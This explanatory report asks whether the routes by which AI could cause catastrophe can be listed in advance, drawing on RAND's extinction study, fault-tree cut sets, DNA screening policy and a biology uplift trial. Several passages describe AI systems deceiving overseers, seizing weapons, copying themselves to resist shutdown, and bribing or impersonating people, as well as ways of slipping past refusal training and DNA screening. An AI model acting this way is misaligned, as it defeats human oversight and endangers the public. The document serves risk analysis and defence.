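# Can the ways AI could cause a catastrophe be listed in advance?

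## What it would mean to list every route to catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a large disaster in several ways, and developers, governments and researchers keep lists of them. Common entries are help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that slip out of human control. Before a developer releases a new system, assessors test it against such a list. They might check whether the system can guide an untrained person through difficult laboratory work, or how well it finds weaknesses in software. But assessors can write tests only for dangers somebody has thought of. The reassurance these tests can give depends on whether the dangers can all be listed, and on whether anyone could tell that the list was complete.

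The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, casts doubt on whether testing could complete the list. It concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every future failure because people use these systems in too many different ways. For instance, simple rewordings of a harmful request have got past training that taught models to refuse it. The report adds that a clean test result does not mean the risk is low, since testers with little access or time often miss faults.

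Current testing concentrates on known dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys just over 200 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and finds two that address dangers nobody has foreseen. Company policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on processes for finding new kinds of danger. The scores measure written policies, which may differ from what staff do, and they predate the updated policy that Anthropic, one of the twelve, released in February 2026. Low scores also don't show that an unlisted danger exists, because a company's list could happen to be complete.

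### What counts as a catastrophe

A *catastrophe* is either a takeover or an event that kills thousands of people or more. A *takeover* is a lasting loss of humans' ability to direct their own affairs, either to an AI system or to a small group of people using one. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. It is a much narrower outcome and needs its own name because arguments about extinction often don't hold for lesser disasters.

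Which routes belong on the list depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Raising that threshold can remove routes but never add any, because any route that can kill a million people can also kill a thousand. Many routes that can kill a thousand people will never kill a million, so they would drop off the list if the threshold rose from a thousand to a million.

Very few routes could lead to extinction, so an analyst who asks only about extinction, as the American research organisation RAND did in one study, starts with a far shorter list than one who asks about thousands of deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even if modern institutions collapsed. A disaster that killed billions would not cause extinction if anyone survived. An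 argument that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain how a dangerous process would start, cause real harm and spread widely, and why efforts to stop it, survive it and recover from it would all fail. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next.

Thresholds can also be set in dollars. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for AI abilities dangerous enough to justify costly safeguards. He kept threats with a non-trivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion, and ended with six abilities in four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and research on AI itself. The damage threshold ruled out many threats. AI-assisted fraud, for example, fell short because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents,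 before losses reached that scale.

Karnofsky's list is also short because he mostly considered abilities that some humans already have, and he pictured an AI system working through a computer, as a remote employee does. He chose these limits to exclude speculative scenarios in which AI could affect the world in arbitrary ways, but those are the scenarios that worry people who think no list can be complete. He calls the list "not exhaustive" and recommends a formal exercise to list and classify all plausible threats.

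Nielsen (2025) notes in *ASI existential risk* that a catastrophe short of extinction could set off war, the breakdown of infrastructure or ecological collapse, which might then cause extinction. An analyst who excludes a route because its direct death toll is too low may therefore miss a worse catastrophe that it could start. Deaths are also the wrong measure for takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost their influence over where civilization is going. A complete list of ways to kill a million people could leave out every takeover of that kind.

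### Harm classes, routes and attack plans

This report distinguishes three levels of detail in describing dangers. A *harm class* is a broad kind of catastrophe, such as "engineered pandemic". A *route* is a causal path from an AI system's action or assistance to a catastrophe, described by its main steps. For example, a system gives a group expert advice, and the group obtains what it needs, makes a pathogen and releases it. An *attack plan* is a route that specifies the actors, tools, places and times.

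Burglary shows the difference between a harm class, a route and an attack plan. Burglary itself is a harm class, as are fire and flood. The routes are the ways into the house: a door, a window, the roof, a wall, or help from somebody already inside. An attack plan is more specific, such as a particular man using a particular ladder to reach the bathroom window on the Thursday when the family is away. A homeowner can list the routes in a few lines, but she could never list every attack plan, because each new ladder, neighbour or weekday makes another. She doesn't have to, because a good window lock works whatever day the burglar comes and whatever ladder he uses.

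Her postcard could be a *closed list*, one that someone claims leaves nothing out. The claim is plausible for entry into the house, because anyone indoors either came in through the outside of the house or was there already. But if her real aim is to keep her jewellery, the list is incomplete, because a caller posing as a valuer could persuade her to hand it over on the doorstep without ever entering.

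The claim that there are "few enough to list" can therefore be true of harm classes, arguable for routes and false for attack plans. Some apparent disagreements about AI arise because people apply the claim to different things. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) says that the relevant events "cannot be fully enumerated". A few pages later it names four classes of catastrophe from earlier analyses: disruption of critical infrastructure, compromise of energy systems, biological harm and military escalation. The four are given as illustrations, but even a complete list of classes would not contradict the paper, because the events it describes are closer to attack plans. They include actors, actions and surroundings in enough detail for an insurer to estimate the losses.

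### The two positions

One side argues that carrying out a plan to kill thousands of people takes pathogens, weapons materials, access to essential infrastructure, or large amounts of computing power. These are scarce and come from a limited number of places, governments already monitor some of them, and better planning does not produce more of them. On this view, defenders don't need to guess an attacker's plan and can concentrate on the few inputs that every plan requires. Nielsen does not share this view, but he considers a broad version of it the best sceptical reply to his own fears. In that version, societies control biological synthesis equipment, screen orders for genetic sequences, and rely on police, intelligence services and other institutions, with advanced AI helping the defence.

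The opposing view is that a list of routes includes only what its compilers managed to imagine. A system that plans better than they do will search further, and may combine steps that none of them considered dangerous. Thinking harder does not solve this, because the system by assumption thinks better than they do. It also fails because the world is what theorists call a rich domain, a setting too large to search fully, where the known rules do not let a defender exclude outcomes. On this view, people who cannot name the route such a system would take have learned very little about what it could do. Nielsen contrasts the problem with climate science, where physical models can plausibly predict the climate, whereas an artificial superintelligence (a system that outperforms people at virtually any mental task) might act in some decisive way that people cannot predict.

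Nielsen agrees with the other side that even a superintelligence would remain subject to physics, chemistry, biology and economics. They disagree about whether people know those constraints well enough to say which inputs a catastrophe requires. A complete list could also be hard to make without being impossible. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues wrote that analysts would find it difficult to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme risk, especially with highly capable models. Carpenter and colleagues quote the passage but replace "difficult" with "impossible". They do not prove this stronger claim, and most of their evidence concerns how little analysts know at present.

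### Three questions that people run together

"Can we list the routes?" may mean any of three things, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

*Are there finitely many kinds of route?* This is a question about the world rather than about what people know. If every mass killing has to work through one of a handful of physical mechanisms, the number of kinds is finite even if no one has listed them all. The answer also depends on how finely we sort the routes, as it did with the burglar.

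*Can people know all the kinds now?* Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. In their model, each round of scenario-writing moves some events out of the unimagined group, and events join the first group when they happen. Given endless time, every possible event would happen, but they think this unlikely in any finite period. Even if the unimagined group keeps shrinking, an analyst has no direct way to count what is left in it.

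Possible harms are easier to identify in medicine. Doctors testing a new drug may worry that it will damage the liver. They know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it, so the main unknown is how often the drug will cause it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, analysts may not know what could happen or how likely it is. They also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

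Guarding the known routes might be enough, even if people do not know every route. Nielsen recounts how the American weapons designer Ted Taylor made it known that he thought a nuclear bomb could be very simple to make, which prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, and he suggests that the scarcity of fissile material may be the reason. If he is right, controlling the material also protects against designs that the people guarding it have never seen. The evidence is thin, since it could equally be that few amateurs wanted a bomb, but the example shows how a control can work without a complete list of plans.

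Defenders may also know a route thoroughly and still fail to close it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking an essential step in one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that nobody can draw conclusions about total risk before checking the alternative pathways and the weaknesses that several pathways share.

"Enough" also needs a standard, because almost no safeguard eliminates a risk entirely. Karnofsky suggests that, in principle, the damage a safeguard is expected to prevent should outweigh its downsides, including the benefits of AI that it delays. A safeguard could meet that standard and still leave a real chance of catastrophe.

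### A person using AI and an AI system acting alone

The obstacles on a route to catastrophe depend on who or what is attempting it. A person who wants to kill thousands already has the intention and can do physical work, but usually lacks the skill. Karnofsky observes that only a small share of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that fewer still also want to. An AI system that advised as well as a human expert would supply the missing expertise, but the person would still have to get materials and equipment, do the physical work and avoid the police.

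An AI system acting on its own faces other limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: the system has abilities that would let it undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. The last condition depends on how critical the connected systems are, how the AI system can affect the world, and what its operators permit it to do. A system like Karnofsky's remote employee can write, plan and use the internet, but it needs people or machines for anything physical. The police can't arrest it, because it has no body. Its operators can shut it down, though that becomes harder if it has copied itself to other computers.

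A safeguard may therefore work well in one case and badly in the other. Checks on who buys laboratory supplies apply directly to a human plotter, but affect an AI system only when it needs the supplies and has to find someone to order them. Limits on an AI system's permissions do little to stop a person who needs only its advice. The evidence also differs. Researchers can study what human attackers have done, but to assess risks from future AI abilities they rely heavily on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory.

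Nielsen thinks people make too much of the distinction. He sees the danger in the destructive power that advanced AI provides, whoever or whatever uses it. That is a fair point about the stakes, but a defender deciding which inputs to guard still has to know which obstacles each kind of actor would face.

The distinction does not sort every case, either. A person might instruct an AI system to escape control, or a small group might use one to take over a state. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower process in which institutions hand one consequential decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer realistically take them back. This route to takeover involves no plan of attack.

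## The argument that mass killing needs a few physical inputs

A gradual takeover needs no weapon, but killing thousands of people takes some physical means, and the case for guarding a few inputs starts from that fact. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Killing at scale takes a physical agent, meaning something that harms human bodies: an infection, a poison, a blast, heat, or a lack of food or water.
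2. Few agents can kill at scale.
3. Each of those agents needs scarce inputs, such as pathogens, weapons materials or access to essential infrastructure.
4. Intelligence alone does not supply the inputs.
5. So a defender who guards the inputs guards against every plan that uses them, including plans nobody has thought of.

The argument is attractive because a defender who guards the inputs doesn't have to be cleverer than the attacker, know which AI system advised him, or trust its developer's safeguards. But it covers only mass killing, so it doesn't apply to a takeover in which few people die.

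### Guarding a million plans in three places

Safety engineers diagram arguments like this one using fault-tree analysis. They write the accident they fear at the top of a page and work downwards, asking at each level what would cause the event above. They join causes with an "and" if all of them are needed, and with an "or" if any one is enough. A defender can therefore prevent an event by blocking any one of the causes joined by an "and", but must block every cause joined by an "or". For example, a storeroom fire needs fuel, air and a spark, and the spark might come from a faulty cable or a cigarette. Removing the fuel prevents the fire whatever the source of the spark, but replacing the cable does not, because somebody may still smoke.

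A *cut set* is a set of steps that includes at least one necessary step from every route to the outcome, so blocking the whole set blocks every route. For the fire, the fuel is a cut set by itself. The cable and the cigarette together make another, if nothing else can cause a spark. The term has this meaning in the study of networks, where a cut separates two points. Fault-tree engineers use it for nearly the reverse, a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, and they call the defender's set a path set.

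A hypothetical attack shows why cut sets matter. Suppose the attack takes six steps and the attacker has ten ways of doing each. That makes a million possible plans, far more than any defender could study. But one of the steps is to obtain a certain material, and only three firms make it. The ten ways of obtaining it may differ in the cover story, the courier and the date, but they all involve one of those firms. A defender who guards the three firms therefore guards against all million plans without studying any of them. If the attacker finds a hundred ways of doing each step, the number of plans rises to a trillion, but the defender still has only three firms to guard.

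A large number of plans therefore does not refute the argument. Nor does Carpenter and colleagues' claim that catastrophic events cannot all be listed, because their events are close to attack plans. But a route that avoids the shared step does refute it. If the attacker discovers that some common substance can replace the scarce material, he has a new set of plans that don't involve the three firms. The guards there, even if they do their job perfectly, no longer protect anybody from an attacker who knows about the substitute.

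Defenders could choose to block steps other than the acquisition of physical materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks a fictional disaster into a hazard (a superintelligent AI), an event (it creates biological weapons and builds drones) and a consequence (human extinction). According to the paper, people who discuss such scenarios usually concentrate on the hazard, either by trying to prevent anyone from building such a system or by trying to make sure that it shares human preferences. This makes sense in cut-set terms, since every AI-caused catastrophe involves an AI system by definition, so the system alone is a cut set. Advocates of guarding physical inputs are in effect betting that materials are easier to control than software. They have a point when a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because the developer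 can no longer withdraw the copies, but controls on materials remain in place.

### How firm the premises are

The claim that killing takes a physical agent is hard to deny only because the word "agent" covers so much. An attacker could kill people by cutting off a city's water, for example, without bringing anything into the city, but he would need access to the pumps or to the power that drives them. Lists of inputs therefore mix materials with access, which differ because an intruder can copy a stolen password as often as he likes but can't copy a stolen gram of material.

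The claim that only a few agents can kill on a mass scale has some support in the academic literature. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of published work on how humanity might end, discusses a short list of causes: cataclysms like those of the distant past, climate change and environmental damage, nuclear weapons, engineered biology and AI. But the review collects causes that scholars consider plausible, so it could not include one that no scholar has considered. It also covers only extinction, and far more things can kill ten thousand people, including ordinary rifles in the hands of soldiers who already control a population. News coverage also leaves the list open. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported experts' worry that AI could help people make "biological, chemical or other weapons".

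New technology could add to the list. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of what very rapid technological progress might bring, describes flying weapons no larger than a big beetle. Ten billion of them would be more than one for every person alive. The paper also considers nuclear arsenals orders of magnitude larger than today's. The destructive power of the world's explosives has already grown that much once, rising ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because nuclear weapons were invented and mass-produced. An analyst in 1925 listing the weapons that could destroy a city in an instant would have left out nuclear weapons.

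Most of these additions lengthen the list of inputs but don't invalidate the argument. Ten billion small weapons need factories, and a much larger arsenal needs much more weapons material, and neither would be easy to hide. The argument is harder to apply to things that copy themselves, such as synthetic pathogens, mirror bacteria (bacteria built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life) and, in theory, self-replicating machines with no natural predators. An attacker needs very little of something that multiplies, so defenders can't count on noticing a large purchase. They have to control the first specimen, or the tools and skills for making one.

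Even if the inputs are scarce today, they may not stay scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a burst of technological progress would make gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, cheaper and more flexible, and would generally reduce the expertise and resources needed to make a biological weapon.

Sceptics about AI risk rely most on the claim that intelligence does not supply the inputs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the arguments of optimists and pessimists into chains of reasoning, records one speaker's view that making a biological weapon takes real-world expertise that AI cannot provide. It also records an argument, again from one speaker, that a runaway AI would need more energy and materials than the Earth has. These summaries describe how some people reason and don't establish whether they are right. Expertise is also hard to treat as a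 scarce input, because much of it is knowing what to do next and what went wrong last time, and an AI system can advise on both. Manual skill and a working laboratory are harder for AI to provide.

The Nintil essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that a brilliant AI system in a small data centre deep in the Amazon jungle could achieve nothing of interest. But it treats the danger as real in a connected society, where a system can rent computing power more or less anonymously and pass for a human online. It predicts that such a system would start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people. The premise that intelligence alone is not enough therefore depends heavily on the word "alone". A system cannot think a material into existence, but it may be able to work out how to make somebody hand it over. Defenders can still intervene at the point where a person with the material decides whether to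 part with it.

The argument also has a logical gap. Even if every premise is true and each plan for mass killing needs some scarce input, it doesn't follow that every plan must draw from one short list of inputs known in advance, which is what the defender needs. Similarly, every restaurant needs a supplier, but that doesn't mean a handful of suppliers serve all the restaurants. To close the gap, the argument needs the further premise that people already know all the agents that can kill at scale and what each one requires. Somebody would have to establish this by going through the agents one at a time, because thinking about attackers in general can't establish it.

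### The RAND study of extinction scenarios

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND did this for extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes the project as an analysis of scenarios by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report at length, though "wargames" is the site's word.

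They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed if it tried, not whether it would want to.

The team examined three dangers commonly regarded as threats to humanity's existence: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. RAND (2024) had already assessed all three for the US government, along with AI itself, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

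The researchers judged nuclear weapons the least likely means of extinction. Vermeer imagines an AI system launching every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 of them in nine countries. The blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by smoke and ash blocking sunlight) would most likely still leave people alive. Even with the worst choice of targets, the explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The researchers considered three ways AI might cause such a war. A government might build AI into its nuclear decisions, an AI system might deceive the people in charge, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

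That result holds for today's arsenals. According to The Debrief, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel on AI risk that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might.

Disease came closer to being able to kill everyone. In a world of just over eight billion people, a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of those it infected would leave more than 800,000 survivors even if everybody caught it, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI system would have to reach them too. The team could not determine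 whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The result for climate change was a surprise. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Vermeer also notes that whoever produced the gases would have to evade international monitoring.

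The team drew four conditions from these cases that an AI system would have to meet to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as its objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to both persuade people to help and conceal its actions long enough to succeed. It would have to keep working after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer says a system lacking any one of the four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create a system that meets them all, perhaps without meaning to.

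### From three scenarios to every scenario

In Scientific American, Vermeer says any AI system would need the four conditions to wipe out humanity. The report's wording is more careful. According to The Sociable, it applies the conditions to "any of the three scenarios" (nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases). If every route to extinction required all four conditions, defenders could prevent extinction by AI if they blocked any one of them, even if the route was unlisted. But if the conditions hold only for those three scenarios, an unlisted route might need none of them.

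Three cases cannot establish the general claim. That would take a reason why every other case must also meet the condition, and such reasons are easier to give for some of the four conditions than for others. The reason is strongest for control over physical systems, because killing everyone takes physical effects and something has to produce them. The condition that the AI system must outlive its human maintainers looks doubtful even within the study. It makes sense for a pandemic, where somebody would have to pursue the last isolated survivors. For the greenhouse gases, the study lists three minimum requirements: organising chemical manufacture on a large scale, concealing it, and aiming at extinction. Survival without people is not among them, and gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet even if the AI system stopped running.

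The condition is also not a permanent protection, because a system with capable robots would depend less on human maintainers. In separate work on robots that run on human-level AI, RAND warns that their spread could increase the risks to national security, although the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh those risks.

The team treats a hostile objective as a requirement because it judged that none of its scenarios could succeed by accident. That judgment is persuasive for a secret programme to make hundreds of megatons of a chemical, but much less so for routes to catastrophe in general. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system can behave catastrophically without malevolent intent, for instance because its designers specified its goal badly. They also decline to treat properties such as autonomy as a universal checklist, since people can do severe harm with AI systems that have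 very little autonomy.

Most of the conditions also don't apply to catastrophes short of extinction. A human plotter brings his own objective, and the AI system advising him doesn't need to be able to survive the end of civilization. He still needs secrecy and the physical means. So the part of the RAND study that applies to lesser catastrophes is close to the premise that agents need scarce inputs. The study gives that premise some support, but only in three cases, which the researchers chose because they were known physical threats.

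The paper also notes that a capable adversary might combine methods, so a disease that would otherwise leave survivors might leave none during a nuclear war. A cut set still works against combined methods, because a plan that needs two agents fails if a defender blocks either one. But each agent then has to do less of the killing, so assessing each agent separately can understate the danger.

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity, replied to the study with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group objected that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate. It compared the study's method to looking inside the mind of something far smarter than the researchers, and argued that an AI system could take control first and do any killing later. The first objection weakens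 the general claim about the four conditions more than the findings on the three threats, because the number of warheads and the size of the human population do not depend on how clever the attacker is.

The wording of the hypothesis is also a weakness, because it concerns what people can describe. They may fail to describe a scenario because it is impossible or because they haven't thought of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point against a sceptic, Fearon, who asked how anyone could define a superintelligence that, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of. A threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, though the difficulty doesn't make it probable either.

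### Why familiar threats are a reasonable place to start

The RAND team can answer that it was looking for a counterexample. A single good scenario would overturn the hypothesis that none exists, and the sensible place to look for one is among the most destructive things people know about. The search did settle the matter to some extent. If it had failed, the hypothesis would have remained standing but unproven, like any general claim that has survived a few tests. On this reading, three cases are a fair start, as long as no one treats them as all the possibilities.

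The known threats are also a standard for judging unknown ones. Nuclear weapons and pathogens are the products of long effort by states or of evolution. If launching every warhead on Earth would not kill everyone, an unknown method has to be more deadly than that, and anyone who believes in one should explain how it could be. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's article asked whether a critic shouldn't begin by naming a strategy that the study missed, since a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools. The Observatory again replied that killing everyone is easy for whoever already controls them. This reply puts control before the killing, but it doesn't identify a new physical means.

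Known physics also supports the defence. A person in the tenth century could not have foreseen air conditioning, because it relies on physics that nobody then knew. Nintil argues that people today roughly know the laws of physics, and that it is very unlikely that large undiscovered regularities remain for an AI to exploit. The details of an AI's plans might be alien, but the main steps would probably be recognisable, and "a fairly complete set is not unimaginable". That set consists of broad steps, such as acquiring resources or issuing orders to humans, and "fairly complete" falls short of a closed list. People can also know the laws of physics without knowing everything they permit. For example, chemists did not need new physics to make the potent greenhouse gases.

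*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing scenarios by deriving three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. These indicators don't require anyone to guess a method of attack, but for the same reason they don't help much in deciding which supplier or laboratory needs a guard. The scenarios answer such questions fairly directly. Vermeer, for example, recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and restrictions on planet-warming chemicals.

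The last of these recommendations came out of the search. The team began with climate change, which is on everybody's list, and ended with a group of industrial chemicals that a defender watching only carbon dioxide would have missed. People who trust lists can say that the lists already included the right class of harm, and that the new route still required large chemical plants, which governments can monitor. But the result also gives skeptics an argument, because three researchers, without help from anything smarter than themselves, found an extra input to guard within a threat that scientists had studied for decades.

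## Controls on pathogens and weapons materials

The defender in the earlier example had to guard only three firms because nobody else made the scarce material. Weapons-usable uranium and plutonium are close to that case. Toxic chemicals are harder to guard because ordinary industry makes many of them by the tonne. Pathogens fall in between, and they have become harder to guard now that laboratories can build some viruses from made-to-order DNA.

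### Pathogens and made-to-order DNA

The older controls on biological weapons restrict access to the organisms themselves. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it may possess any pathogen or toxin that is on an official list of "select agents". Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have international approval to keep the virus. But many other pathogens still circulate in people and animals, so controls on laboratories can't prevent all access to them.

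These controls also assume that anyone who wants a virus must get it from somebody who has it. In 2002, however, researchers made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening of DNA orders to that experiment. In the mid-2000s private organisations wrote screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use.

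A customer orders DNA by sending a company the sequence of letters that represents it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, companies that screen orders compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether anything about the customer looks suspicious. They then fill, delay or refuse the order.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis "a key choke point" because it turns digital designs into physical instructions for making proteins, whether a design came from a public database or an AI system.

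But controls on DNA synthesis do not block every route to a biological weapon. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"; Wang, 2026) relays comments from the journal Science in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists have many ways of altering DNA without making it from scratch. Some laboratories also print DNA on their own benchtop machines, so no supplier sees an order.

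### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening DNA orders, replacing a framework from 2024. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen orders with software that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, confirm who their customers are, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. With limited exceptions, benchtop machines must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.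 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science that the move from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress. The policy's main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal money, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers serving both kinds of customer will screen everybody, but nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers saves money by not screening.

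The policy also has no force outside the United States, and it only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the benchtop machines that laboratories already use. NIST has a lot to do quickly and no guaranteed funding for the work. A later administration could rewrite the policy.

Congress could close most of the domestic gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, S. 3741, that would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers. Neither it nor a related House bill had become law by mid-November 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for such a law. Its signatories included leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft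 AI. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law, because those that pay for screening now compete with those that don't.

European law is further behind. The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025, partly to address national screening rules that it described as "divergent or absent". Health ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, so most of the legislative process was still to come. The British government issued guidance in October 2024 that asked companies to screen orders and customers, but did not make this a legal duty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply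 to sell to American buyers.

There is no reliable public count of the providers that screen. Many major companies screen voluntarily, but others don't. Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets suggest that today's figures are lower. About 34 per cent of the world's providers are in China, beyond the reach of American law.

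Even 80 per cent would leave a large gap, because a buyer needs only one supplier to fill the order (in a fault tree, the suppliers would be joined by an "or"). If exactly 80 per cent of companies screened and one in ten of those missed a dangerous sequence, an order sent to a random company would have a 28 per cent chance of getting through. That is why Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which companies might fill an order. A buyer who has to guess risks being reported to the police each time, but would risk very little if they knew of one careless supplier.

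### Dangerous sequences that are on no list

Screening software has mostly looked for orders that resemble known dangerous sequences, so it might miss a sequence that does the same harm but looks different. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this with AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. heise online's *Study* reports that they created more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's page on the study.

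The researchers then worked with the industry on a fix. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the updated software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. This figure can't be compared directly with the thousands of earlier misses, which came from the whole set of variants. The study tested software and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be harmful, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out.

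This result gives both sides of the argument about lists some support. Defenders found the weakness before any known attacker did, and they released the repair before the paper was published. DNA suppliers also remain a chokepoint, since anyone making a redesigned protein still has to get the DNA from one. But the suppliers had been letting through sequences they would have wanted to stop, and they learned this only because somebody thought to try redesigned proteins. The repair covers that method of disguise but may not cover others. Someone also has to pay for updates indefinitely and check that every supplier installs them.

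AI can now design more than variants of known proteins. In an August 2026 study described in the Hindustan Times article, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and may be useful in medicine. The study does not show that AI could design a human pathogen, but it weakens the assumption that a new threat will closely resemble an old one.

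### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

A plotter with the right DNA still needs practical skill to turn it into a working virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI can supply that skill. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

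Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of that process, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). That difference is well within what chance would produce. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people somewhat, made no difference or more than doubled their chance of success. However, the group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

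The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

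The trial also did not test controls on materials, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. It does provide evidence on whether skill is scarce, but that evidence is mixed. More than nine in ten participants failed even though they had everything they needed, so skill is a serious obstacle. But five novices completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. The exercises were separate and partly simplified, and nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry a project from start to finish.

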